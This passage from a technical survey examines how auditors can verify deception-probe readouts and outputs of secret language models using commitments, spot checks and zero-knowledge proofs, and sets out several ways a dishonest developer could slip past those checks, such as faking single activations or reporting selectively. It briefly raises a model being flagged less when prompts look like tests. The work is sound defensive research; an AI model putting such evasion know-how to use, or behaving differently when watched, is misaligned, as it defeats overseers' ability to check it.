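All three models in Liu's tests have public weights, so anyone can record the reference values. An auditor with the weights also has simpler options. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a record of the strongest activations in the last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the auditor can rerun the model on the same text and compare its activations with the record. *DiFR*'s version compares random projections of the activations, and it detected a switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens of output. Both methods work on any text and need no library of reference prompts.

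A reference library would be most useful for a closed model, but only the developer can run such a model to fill the library. A dishonest developer could calibrate on a substitute and serve the same substitute later. The audit would still detect a switch made after calibration, but it couldn't establish that the first model was the right one. The developer could also overstate the noise. If every σ in the Qwen library were three times as large, the imitator's score would fall from 4.19 to 1.40 and the imitator would pass.

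The developer and auditor have to agree on one particular SAE and fix it with a commitment. The auditor can't train its own instead, because it would need the secret activations, and even with them it would probably get different features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) found that a very small change in the training data can have the same effect. When an SAE was retrained on activations stored at 16 instead of 32 bits, only 60.6% of the features survived, even though an existing SAE gave almost identical readings on both versions, with a mean correlation of 0.99997.

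The auditor can get trustworthy references by supervising the calibration on the developer's premises, which requires access to the running model but not a copy of the weights. Alternatively, the developer can prove the references with a system such as zkLLM. The developer would commit to the weights, run the 96 prompts up to the chosen layer, and prove the resulting features. At zkLLM's original speed, this would take about eight hours on one card for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, and less for short prompts. The developer would need to do this only once per set of prompts.

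Such a proof would tie the means to the committed weights, but not the standard deviations, which describe floating-point runs that the proof doesn't cover. The integer copy inside the proof may also differ from the served model by more than honest runs differ from each other. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the integer copy had the same most likely next token as the original at only about 85% of positions. The threshold would have to be higher to allow for this difference, and raising it makes imitation easier.

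The developer may also object to the openings, because many of them together would reveal a lot about how the model represents text. Anyone who has the SAE's directions can use an opened list to compute an approximate activation. Shorter lists would reveal less. When Liu reduced the list from 32 features to 4, an imitator's score stayed at nearly five times the threshold, so most of the list may be unnecessary for recognising a model. But four features would give a far worse estimate of a probe's score than 32.

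## Checking random paths through a committed trace

Feature traces depend on reference values that only the developer of a closed model can supply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that needs no reference values, because the auditor checks the committed activations against the committed weights. The developer commits to every intermediate value of a forward pass, and the auditor recomputes a few of them. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM, but the guarantee is statistical instead of cryptographic, and the developer has to reveal some of the weights.

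### From the output back to the input

The developer publishes a Merkle root for the weights once. For each request, it also sends the output and a Merkle root for the execution trace, the record of all intermediate values. The auditor then follows a random path through the trace.

1. The auditor picks one value in the output layer. The developer opens that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it (its parents), and the weights that connect them.
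2. The auditor recomputes the value from its parents and compares.
3. The auditor picks one of the parents at random and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input.

The auditor rejects if any check fails. A simpler test would recompute values at random places without following a path. The team decided against it because the values of two models differ mostly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path goes through every layer and ends at an input that the developer can't change.

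The team doesn't discuss probes, but a path could also start at a probe score. The score becomes an extra output value whose parents are the entries of h. In the toy model, the developer opens h = (5, 3), and the auditor recomputes the score of 1.85. If the auditor then picks the second entry, the developer opens its weights (2, −1), and the auditor confirms that 2·2 − 1·1 = 3.

If the developer instead reports −0.15 with the invented activation (1, 3), the first check still passes. An auditor who next picks the first entry detects the lie, because the committed weights give 5 instead of 1, but one who picks the second entry finds no mismatch. A single path therefore catches this developer half the time.

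The auditor can verify the probe and score links with certainty because it sees all of h and computes the score itself. Whether it catches an error in the activation link depends on which random path it checks.

### Separability in place of soundness

The team's formal guarantee covers a developer who runs some other model on the same prompt and commits honestly to that model's values. The team calls this other-model soundness and derives it from two conditions:

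- **Separation.** If the outputs of the two models differ by at least δ_out, their traces differ by at least δ_trace, except with probability ε_sep.
- **A good test.** The test accepts a trace that differs by δ_trace or more with probability at most ε_tst.

A wrong output can then pass only if the traces are unusually close or the test misses the difference, so the auditor accepts it with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. No theorem shows that real networks meet these conditions, so the team relies on measurements.

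For a linear probe, the separation condition follows from arithmetic. If the same probe gives scores s and s′ on two activations, the activations are at least |s − s′| / ‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. In the toy case, the scores 1.85 and −0.15 differ by 2 and ‖w‖ is about 0.56, so the activations must be at least about 3.6 apart, and they are in fact 4 apart. Finding a good test is harder, because the two activations can differ in only one entry, as they do here.

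### The experiments

The team measured a "separation value" at each layer by applying the committed model's weights to the genuine activations and to the other activations, then taking the difference between the results.

| Comparison | Lowest separation reported |
|---|---|
| Two image classifiers, dogs vs cats and dogs vs squirrels, over 176,100 paths | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version, on 25 texts | 0.013 |
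| A forged Llama run that gradient descent fitted to the genuine output | 0.373 |
| A forged Llama run with the most and least likely next tokens swapped | 0.031 |

The Llama comparison is the most relevant because a developer could easily have two versions of one model. The average separation was 0.013 in the first block, between 0.096 and 0.123 in blocks 9 to 24, and 0.267 in the last block. An auditor who starts at a mid-layer probe would therefore have a weaker signal than one who starts at the output.

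The forgery results are limited evidence that the path test would catch a forgery. In the swap attack, the attacker alters the last token's values just before the first block and runs the genuine model from there. Every later value follows correctly from the committed weights, so a path can fail only at the altered step, and only if the path is still on the last token there. The separation value measures how far the forged run is from the honest one, which the auditor doesn't have. It doesn't measure how often the path test would reject the forged run.

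The auditor also needs a tolerance, because floating-point results vary slightly. The team suggests 0.0001. But 16-bit numbers just above 1 are at least 0.001 apart, so a model that computes with them would often fail the check even when run honestly. A looser tolerance helps attackers. One attack works backward from the desired output by inverting each layer. On a small three-layer network, it never succeeded at a tolerance of 0.0001, but it succeeded in about 12% of cases at 0.01 and 73% at 0.1.

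Small errors can also add up. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Or Zamir that uses small deviations at every layer to steer a network's final result. A developer could try to steer a probe score the same way, and every path would still pass the check.

### One false value among thousands

None of the experiments covers the cheapest attack on a probe score, which is to change a single entry of h. The team acknowledges the underlying limit: if the widest layer has N values and only one is false, a random path hits it with probability 1/N. At a width of 4,096, the developer can change one entry, report the score that follows from it, and almost always get away with it. With k paths the auditor's chance is

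1 − (1 − 1/4,096)ᵏ,

which takes about 12,300 paths to reach 95%. The team leaves soundness against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

A single altered entry may look suspicious, since the auditor sees all of h. If its probe weight is 0.05, lowering the score by 2 takes a change of 40. But the developer can spread the change over 100 such entries at 0.4 each, and a random path would still catch an altered entry only 2.4% of the time. Checking every entry of h doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can alter a value one layer earlier and compute everything after it correctly.

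*Seal, Then Sample* avoids this weakness by using sumcheck to prove whole chunks of the run. Each proof covers every value in its chunk, so hiding the lie in one entry doesn't help. The Llama-2-70B run has 163 chunks, and the developer proves the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. A single false chunk in the middle has a 3/161 chance of being sampled, or 1.9%, which is about 76 times the chance with a random path. If the developer repeats the same lie in every audit, 160 independent audits have a 95% chance of catching it.

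The method is slow. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five took 21 minutes, after 13.5 hours of integer inference on a CPU. For a probe at a middle layer, the developer would have about half as many chunks to choose from, which would roughly double the chance of detection.

### Sizes and times

The team timed the path protocol on Llama-2-7B, on the machine it used for its zkLLM comparison. The trace has 192 tables, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers.

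| | Path protocol | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the trace, or proving | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| One Merkle opening | 0.007 ms | – |
| Verification | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | 1.7 MB, or 3.4 MB with weights | 183 kB |

The larger proof size applies to an audit, because the auditor has only a commitment to the weights, so the developer must send the weights on the path. If the 64 rows stand for 64 tokens, a 2,048-token text would take about 0.19 seconds to commit.

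The proof size probably leaves out the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens, which the auditor also needs to check an attention step. Before compression, the activations take up 3.14 MB, which is almost exactly one row of four-byte numbers from each of the 192 tables. Because each leaf of the Merkle tree is a whole row, including the keys and values would add about 2 MB per layer for 64 tokens, and about 2 GB over the full model for 2,048 tokens. Smaller leaves would reduce this considerably.

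### What the auditor learns about the model

If including the weights doubles the size of the proof, each path reveals about as many weights as activations, or about 790,000. That is 0.012% of the weights in Llama-2-7B. An audit with 300 paths would reveal at most 3.5% of them, which a developer might accept.

Checking more paths reveals more of the model's weights to the auditor. Suppose every layer has N values. Each path reveals the incoming weights of one value per layer, so after k paths the auditor has seen, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ of the weights. This is also the probability of catching a single false value, because the auditor catches it exactly when a path reveals its incoming weights. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching one false value will therefore see about 95% of the weights.

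The opened activations reveal even more, because each path shows complete rows before and after a weight matrix. In the toy model, the input (2, 1) gives (5, 3) and the input (1, 0) gives (1, 2). If the first row of weights is (a, b), then 2a + b = 5 and a = 1, so the row is (1, 3). The second row follows in the same way, so two input-output pairs reveal all four weights, including any that the developer never opened.

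Ignoring rounding errors, about 4,096 different pairs of rows would be enough to reconstruct a matrix with 4,096 inputs, or about 14 paths for each of 300 prompts. Attention makes the reconstruction harder because it mixes tokens, but a developer should assume that a few thousand paths reveal most of the layers they pass through.

As a remedy, the team suggests proving in zero knowledge that the values on the path satisfy the equations. This should be much faster than zkLLM because the path contains far less arithmetic than the full model. However, the proof would also have to cover the hashes, and SHA-256 would take about 2.5 billion constraints for the opened activations and weights. The developer would need a hash function better suited to proof systems, and committing would then take longer than 5.8 milliseconds.

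The paper includes another protocol that reveals much less but needs a second party that has the weights, such as a government institute. If the two parties report different results and at least one is honest, a referee can find out which one by repeatedly halving the trace until it reaches the first value they disagree on. For the 50 million values in the Llama trace, this takes about 26 rounds. The referee then recomputes that one value, so it sees only a few thousand weights.

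### IMMACULATE: sampling requests instead of values

In *IMMACULATE*, the provider logs the logits, the model's raw predictions for the next token, for every request and returns a commitment to them with each answer. It has to produce a proof for only a few random requests. Logging takes about 1 kB per token and lowers throughput by at most 1%.

The auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends a prompt, and identifies itself only after receiving the answer. The provider must then recompute the logits with the full-precision version of the committed model, using the same output tokens, and prove how far the logged logits are from the recomputed ones. The proof doesn't require the two to be equal, so it allows for floating-point differences.

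The distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. For Llama-3-70B, it exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have a large distance.

Across four models and three datasets, this rule caught 1.3 to 10.3% of answers computed with 8-bit numbers and 42 to 99% of answers from a smaller model. The team estimates that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from a few thousand requests.

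The design allows for zero-knowledge proofs, but the experiments didn't use them. The team ran the recomputation in an enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Even without cryptographic proofs, this took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference.

A developer could log probe readouts in the same way. With each answer, it would return a hash of the prompt, the answer, the score and a random string. If the auditor selected that answer, the developer would prove that the logged score is within a fixed tolerance of the score from the committed model. The tolerance would prevent an honest developer from failing because of rounding in the integer copy, but it would also let a dishonest one lower every score by that amount. If auditors want to choose new probes later, the developer would also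 have to log the activation, which takes about 8 kB per token at a width of 4,096, eight times what *IMMACULATE* logs.

*IMMACULATE*'s assumptions about the provider fit probe audits less well. It assumes that a dishonest provider wants to save money, cheats on at least 10% of requests, and never does anything that costs more than honest service. A developer with one alarming score to hide may break all three.

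### How many reports to check

If a share f of the reports is false and each check exposes a false report with probability d, then n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ.

With a full proof, d is practically 1. If 1% of reports are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of reports hardly matters if it is large. Weaker checks require far more samples for the same 95%:

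| False reports | Full proof | Three of 161 chunks, one false | One path, one false value among 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,600 | 123,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 16,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 161,000 | 12 million |

*IMMACULATE* calculates in the same way that about 3,000 audits are needed if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches 1% of false answers. That is manageable for a service that handles billions of requests.

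Sampling is much weaker against a single lie. If a developer reports 1,000 scores and falsifies only the one that would cause alarm, 300 full proofs have a 30% chance of catching it. The penalty would then have to be more than 3.3 times the developer's gain to make the lie unprofitable. For one false chunk on Llama-2-70B, *Seal, Then Sample* calculates that the penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain, even if the auditor checks every request. When a few prompts matter far more than the rest, the auditor should require full proofs for all of those and sample only the others.

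## From single scores to an audit result: ZkAudit and the choice of test inputs

Spot checks help an auditor find out whether a developer reports its scores honestly. In most audits, the auditor also wants to know about the model itself, for example how often a deception probe flags it on a certain kind of prompt. This requires a rule for combining many readouts into one number, and the developer has to prove that it applied the rule to all of them. The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a bad choice can make a sound proof worthless.

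### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZkAudit, a protocol that lets a developer prove the result of any computation on its training data and weights. The developer begins by proving how it trained the model:

1. It commits to every training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. It takes random bits from a public source, which determine the order in which training goes through the examples.
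3. It proves every step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

After that, anyone can send the developer a function F. The developer computes F(data, weights), publishes the result and proves that it came from the committed data and weights. F could check whether the training set contains images similar to a photographer's work, or find where a recommender system ranks a certain post.

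The team tried this on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a recommender system for films.

| Audit | What F computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 points | Where one item ranks, from 600 random samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 point | The same, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | How similar each training image is to a protected one | $108 |
| Counterfactual | What changes if the developer trains again with other inputs or settings | $8,456 |

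The cost of the counterfactual audit equals about nine months' rental of one cloud machine at the $1.286 an hour the team paid. That cost is presumably an estimate, since the team ran the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving all of it. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision.

At the highest precision, the image classifiers lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. Rounding down instead of to the nearest integer had a much larger effect, lowering the accuracy of three versions of MobileNet by 9.6 to 11.3 points on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

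These speeds are too slow to prove the training of a large language model. A probe audit doesn't need such a proof, because the auditor wants to know how the committed model behaves, not where its weights came from.

The idea is more useful for the probe. If the developer publishes only a commitment to the probe, the auditor can't tell whether the developer fitted it to detect deception or picked one that never raises an alarm. The developer could rule this out by proving that it fitted the probe on agreed examples with agreed labels. For logistic regression, it wouldn't have to prove every training step. The usual fitting rule, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights, has exactly one best solution, and at that solution the gradient

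g = (1/n) Σ (σ(w·hᵢ) − yᵢ) hᵢ + λw

is zero. Here hᵢ is the activation for example i, yᵢ is 1 if the label is "deceptive" and 0 otherwise, and σ is the fixed curve that turns a score into a probability. (Adding a constant 1 to every activation makes the offset b one more entry of w.) If the developer proves that the length of g is at most ε, then w is within ε/λ of the best solution. This takes one proved forward pass per training example, plus very little extra arithmetic.

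### Attestations for a fixed model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) does not cover training. The developer runs a fixed model on a test set, proves each output and bundles the proofs into a "verifiable evaluation attestation". Every proof includes a hash of the model's weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same weight hash produces it.

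They describe three ways to bundle the proofs. The developer can publish all of them with the outputs. Anyone can then compute other statistics from the outputs, and might find, for example, that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people. But competitors can also use the outputs to train an imitation. The developer can instead merge the proofs into one, which South and colleagues recommend mainly for publication on a blockchain. Both uses of the outputs remain possible as long as the outputs stay public. The third option is to prove only the final figure, such as the accuracy, and keep the outputs secret. An auditor then has to check the code that computes the figure and can't examine anything else.

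The system accepted almost any kind of model, but it was slow. The largest language model tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB proving key. In the same year, zkLLM produced a proof for a model about 28,000 times as large in about ten minutes.

### Confidential Guardian: proving calibration

A proof of correct inference can miss the problem an auditor is looking for. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender whose model makes no decision when its confidence is low, which sends the applicant into a slow review. A dishonest lender could build a model with artificially low confidence for a group it wants to deter. The model's predictions would still be accurate, so an accuracy audit would find nothing. The proof would succeed because the low confidence really is the model's output.

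Rabanser and colleagues therefore have the developer prove that the confidence scores are calibrated. This means that of all predictions with 80% confidence, for instance, about 80% turn out to be right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the calibration error on a reference dataset is below a public limit.

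The reference dataset must cover the affected group well. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time for this group but reports a confidence of 60%. This 35-point gap raises the ECE by at most 17.5 points if the group makes up half of the dataset, but by at most 0.35 points if the group makes up 1%. An auditor could easily mistake the smaller increase for noise.

The same proof would work for a probe that returns probabilities, if the auditor has labelled examples. It could show that a probe's scores are too low on some kinds of prompts. But a well-calibrated probe may still detect nothing. If 10% of the examples are deceptive, a probe that returns 10% for every input is perfectly calibrated, yet it can't distinguish the deceptive examples from the rest. An auditor should therefore ask for proved error rates as well.

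### Proving a flagged share

For a probe audit, F is usually a count. Before the auditor reveals any test input, the two sides should publish

- the weight commitment, the architecture and the numerical rules;
- the probe or a commitment to it, the layer and the token rule;
- the threshold τ above which a score counts as flagged;
- the number of inputs and the method by which the auditor will draw them;
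- the summary to report, the limit for passing, and a deadline.

If any of these isn't fixed in advance, the developer can adjust it after seeing the scores. For example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would put the toy model's score of 1.85 below it.

For each input i, the developer proves the score sᵢ with a forward pass on the committed weights, and then a flag fᵢ that is 1 if sᵢ is above τ and 0 otherwise. In integer arithmetic this takes two conditions:

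fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) = 0,

fᵢ(sᵢ − τ − 1) + (1 − fᵢ)(τ − sᵢ) is not negative.

In the toy model, a threshold of 1 becomes 256. The inputs (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 474, 26 and 410, so the correct flags are 1, 0 and 1. For the score of 474, the second condition gives 217 with f = 1. If the developer claimed f = 0, the condition would give −218, which would fail the range check.

The developer can prove the total without revealing the individual flags. It can commit to each flag in the same way as NanoZK commits to activations, and these commitments have the useful property that their product is a commitment to the sum. With remainders modulo 23 again standing in for the elliptic curve, the commitment to a flag f is 2ᶠ · 13ʳ for a random r. If the developer draws 2, 3 and 4 as its random numbers, the three commitments are 16, 12 and 13. The auditor multiplies them and gets 2,496, which leaves the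 remainder 12. The developer reveals only the total number of flags, 2, and the total of the random numbers, 9. The auditor checks that 2² · 13⁹ also leaves 12. It now knows that two of the three inputs raised a flag, but not which two. (The proof for each input must also show that the flag in the commitment is the one that follows from the score.)

Error rates work the same way. If the auditor has labels, the share of deceptive examples that the probe misses is

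Σ yᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / Σ yᵢ,

and the auditor can compute it from the total number of flags among the deceptive examples. It therefore multiplies only those commitments. An AUROC takes more work because the developer must compare every deceptive example with every honest one. With 369 of each, this means 136,161 comparisons, which is still very little next to the forward passes.

Using many proofs weakens the guarantee slightly, because the audit fails if any of them is false. With 738 proofs at about 127 bits of security each, the whole audit has about 117 bits, which is more than enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow for a loss of about 25 bits in a training run with millions of steps.

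### Selective reporting

A developer can also mislead an auditor using only valid proofs, by choosing which ones to hand over. Suppose the probe flags 80 of 738 inputs, or 10.8%. If the developer leaves out 40 of the flagged inputs, the share falls to 5.7%. To prevent this, the public statement should contain a digest of the complete, numbered list of inputs, and the auditor should check that the total covers every numbered input exactly once. An input without a proof by the deadline has to count as flagged.

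Repeated audits are harder to deal with. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each audit because of a lucky sample. A developer that goes through 20 audits and publishes only the best result has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A public log can prevent this if the auditor registers each audit before drawing the inputs and publishes the outcome of every audit, including those the developer abandoned.

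Trying many probes, layers or thresholds on the same inputs causes the same problem. The simplest remedy is to choose one probe, layer and threshold in advance. If the auditor wants results for 20 such combinations, it can use a larger sample so that all 20 estimates are probably accurate at once.

The developer could also commit to several models and submit only the best one. The certificate would be correct but would apply only to that commitment. Customers would then need proof that their answers come from the certified model. South and colleagues describe challenges meant to provide this proof.

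South and colleagues also consider developers that publish only a hash of a private test set and prove their results on it. These proofs could show that a new model does better than an old one on the same test. A result on its own means almost nothing, because the developer could have filled the test set with prompts that never raise an alarm.

### What the results reveal about the model

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the result, and for some functions F the result alone reveals the secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the extreme example of a function that returns the training data. A developer would probably refuse to compute such a function.

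Linear scores are a less obvious case. Two were enough to recover the toy model's activation, and at a width of 4,096 the auditor needs scores from 4,096 different probes. If M is the matrix whose rows are the probes' weights, the scores are s = Mh + b. When no probe is a combination of the others, M has an inverse, and the auditor can compute

h = M⁻¹(s − b).

Apart from rounding errors, this is the whole activation. With only 4,095 scores, the possible activations would form a line, and each further missing score would add a dimension to the set of possibilities.

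Using one probe on many inputs reveals much less about the activations than using many probes on one input. An audit with one probe and 738 inputs gives the auditor 738 equations, but each concerns a different activation with 4,096 unknown entries. Publishing only the average score also protects the individual activations to some extent, because that score depends only on the average activation, and even 4,096 probes would reveal only that average.

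The developer can disclose even less by publishing flags or counts. The table gives upper limits on the information in one audit of 738 inputs.

| Published result | Information at most |
|---|---|
| Every score, at 32 bits each | 23,616 bits |
| Every flag | 738 bits |
| The number of flags | 9.5 bits |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |

For comparison, a single activation of 4,096 entries is 65,536 bits at 16 bits per entry. But flags and counts can leak more than they seem to. An auditor who may vary the threshold can find a 32-bit score with 32 yes-or-no answers by halving the range of possible scores each time. If two audits cover the same inputs except for one extra input in the second, the difference between their counts is the extra input's flag. The developer should therefore accept only one threshold per probe and refuse nearly identical sets of inputs.

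If the developer publishes only a count, the auditor can't tell how many scores are so close to the threshold τ that rounding in the integer copy could have changed their flags. The auditor could ask for a second count, of all scores within a fixed margin of τ, which would disclose at most another 9.5 bits.

### Cryptographic model certification

Luck and colleagues use the term cryptographic model certification for protocols that prove a property of a secret model, such as its accuracy or fairness. A model can pass on inputs that its developer knew in advance and fail on fresh inputs of the same kind. The proof is still sound in that case, but it covers only one fixed dataset, and the auditor wants to know about all the inputs that the dataset is supposed to represent.

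Their security definition therefore separates three statements. For a probe audit with a limit t on the flagged share, they are:

- **F**, the property the auditor wants: the share among all prompts of the relevant kind is at most t;
- **f**, the test: the share in the auditor's sample is at most t + δ;
- **F̃**, the property the auditor can rely on: the share among all prompts is at most t + 2δ.

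Luck and colleagues require the usual binding and zero-knowledge properties, and they require that a developer whose model satisfies F almost always passes. They also adapt knowledge soundness to this setting. If the auditor accepts, the developer must, except with a small probability, have a model that matches the commitment and satisfies a weaker property, F̃. The weaker property is necessary because no finite sample determines the true share exactly.

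Their protocol template has three steps.

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh inputs at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test f on these inputs.

zkLLMPoT follows the same order, and Luck and colleagues prove that this order is enough. Suppose that, for every fixed model that violates F̃, a random sample passes the test with probability at most p. A dishonest developer then gets a bad model through with a probability of at most about p plus the soundness error of the proof system. The second term is negligible for a full proof, so the remaining uncertainty is purely statistical. The argument works because the commitment fixes the model before the auditor draws the sample, which makes the two independent.

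They also reviewed nine published schemes, none of which concerns probes, and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable.

| Verdict | Schemes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof, P2NIA | The developer supplies the data on which the certificate rests |
| Vulnerable with public test data | A 2020 scheme for decision trees, zkCNN, ezDPS | The papers don't fix when the developer sees the test data and suggest public datasets |
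| Resistant | FairProof, OATH, a 2022 scheme for neural networks | Certificates for each customer's own input, checks on customers' queries, or a commitment before the test |

The verdict on OATH is somewhat generous. According to the accompanying discussion, OATH's initial check is vulnerable if the developer supplies the data, but the later checks on customers' queries make up for this. Even the resistant schemes prove results only for the tested inputs and don't derive a bound for new ones.

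Luck and colleagues stress that they haven't broken any of the cryptography. The three schemes in the middle row become secure if the auditor uses them as the proof in step 3 of the template. Confidential-DPproof certifies that a developer trained its model with a certain privacy method. Fresh inputs don't help there, because the developer necessarily chooses the training data.

ZkAudit and the attestations of South and colleagues aren't among the nine. ZkAudit fits the template if F comes with fresh inputs, because the developer has committed to the weights by then. An attestation on a public benchmark doesn't fit, a limit that South and colleagues acknowledge.

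### How many inputs an audit needs

The sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true share is p and the share in a random sample of n inputs is q, then

P(|q − p| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

For an estimate within 5 points at 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05 with δ = 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 · 0.05²) = 737.8, so the auditor needs 738 fresh inputs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many prompts of this kind exist.

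An auditor who only wants an upper limit on the share can drop the factor of 2 and needs 600.

| Margin | Estimate in both directions | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 150 |
| 5 points | 738 | 600 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 3,745 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 14,979 |

ZkAudit's sample sizes of 600 and 14,979 match the right-hand column, although the paper describes the results as estimates within 5 points and 1 point. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound.

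To estimate all 20 combinations of probe, layer and threshold to within 5 points at once, the auditor divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. This raises the sample size only from 738 to 1,337. An auditor needs more inputs to compare two groups, such as to check whether the probe flags the model less often when a prompt looks like a test. Under the bound that Luck and colleagues derive for fairness audits, estimating the difference to within 10 points requires 877 inputs per group, and estimating it to within 5 points requires 3,506 per group.

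The test f is lenient so that honest developers pass. With t = 5% and δ = 5 points, the auditor accepts a sample with up to 10% flagged inputs, and a pass guarantees only that the true share is at most 15%. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 inputs with δ = 2 points, or 40,000 with δ = 1 point. Either choice keeps both kinds of error below one in 1,000.

For rare flags, an exact calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If none of the 738 inputs raises a flag, the true share is below 0.41% at 95% confidence, because a larger share would produce no flags less than 5% of the time. To show at the same confidence that the share is at most 5%, an auditor can accept up to about 26 flags out of 738.

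All these numbers assume independent draws. If the auditor writes 74 prompts and makes ten variants of each, the results within a group will resemble each other, and the sample may be little more informative than 74 independent inputs. The bounds also apply only to the kind of prompt the auditor draws from. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers the behaviour, a sample of 738 has a 0.7% chance of including such a prompt.

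### Keeping the inputs fresh

The developer has to see the inputs to run the model on them, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next model. Luck and colleagues name three ways to address this but leave a detailed comparison to later work.

The auditor can collect new inputs for every audit. It can also audit continuously on real customers' queries, as OATH does. A third option is secure multi-party computation, which lets the two sides compute a result together while each keeps its data secret. This would hide the inputs even during the audit, but the two sides would have to exchange an enormous amount of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network this way, with protection against dishonest participants, could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic. An audit needs only forward passes, but a language model is far larger than that network.

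A large pool of prompts would make collection easier. The auditor could write 100,000 prompts, publish the root of a Merkle tree over them, and use a public source of random numbers to pick 738 after the developer has committed to its model. The developer would see only those 738, and the auditor could prove that they belong to the pool. The auditor would then remove them from the pool, so one pool would last for 135 audits. The developer would learn what the prompts look like over time, but the bound would still hold for the prompts that remain. It applies to any model that the developer fixes before the draw.

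## What proofs cost, and an estimate for a frontier model

An audit of 738 inputs requires proving 738 forward passes. The other steps add little expense, so the cost of the audit depends mainly on how fast a developer can prove a forward pass. Researchers have timed such proofs on models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to one with 400 billion.

### Published systems

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved a forward pass of GPT-2 on a 32-token text. Their best time was 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server processor. An earlier system, ZKML, took 67 minutes for the same model.

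Part of the gain comes from rounding less often, since every rounding takes a lookup. zkGPT merges neighbouring operations so that the prover rounds once for several of them. Without this merging, the proof took 33.2 seconds. The prover also commits to the intermediate results at the start, which lets it check many steps in parallel. Without these early commitments, the proof took 36.5 seconds. A probe could also attach to the commitments, as in zkLLMPoT and NanoZK.

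In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) report proving 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855. Their system proves that a finished text is a correct output of the model, without repeating its generation inside the circuit.

zkPyTorch, a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues, gives 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 on a single processor core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an IT company's comparison of published figures, points out that the preprint describes no experimental setup.

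Wang applied the earlier method of joining layers by fingerprints to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain a large number of alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The integer version, ZK-DeepSeek, takes up 2.5 TB, while the original takes up 680 GB.

Wang timed single components on a text of 24 tokens, but not a whole forward pass. Proving the choice of experts in one layer took 41 minutes. Proving one matrix product with 3.7 million weights took almost 57 hours. About 95% of that time went into a proof about the weights, which can be reused for later inputs. At that rate, preparing the reusable proofs for all 671 billion parameters would take the workstation more than 1,100 years. A model of this size would require a speedup of several orders of magnitude,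 which Wang expects from a version for graphics cards.

The newest system, FlashProve, proves that a committed model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and introduced it on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). (FlashProve-Next, mentioned earlier, is a separate design by Song.) The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

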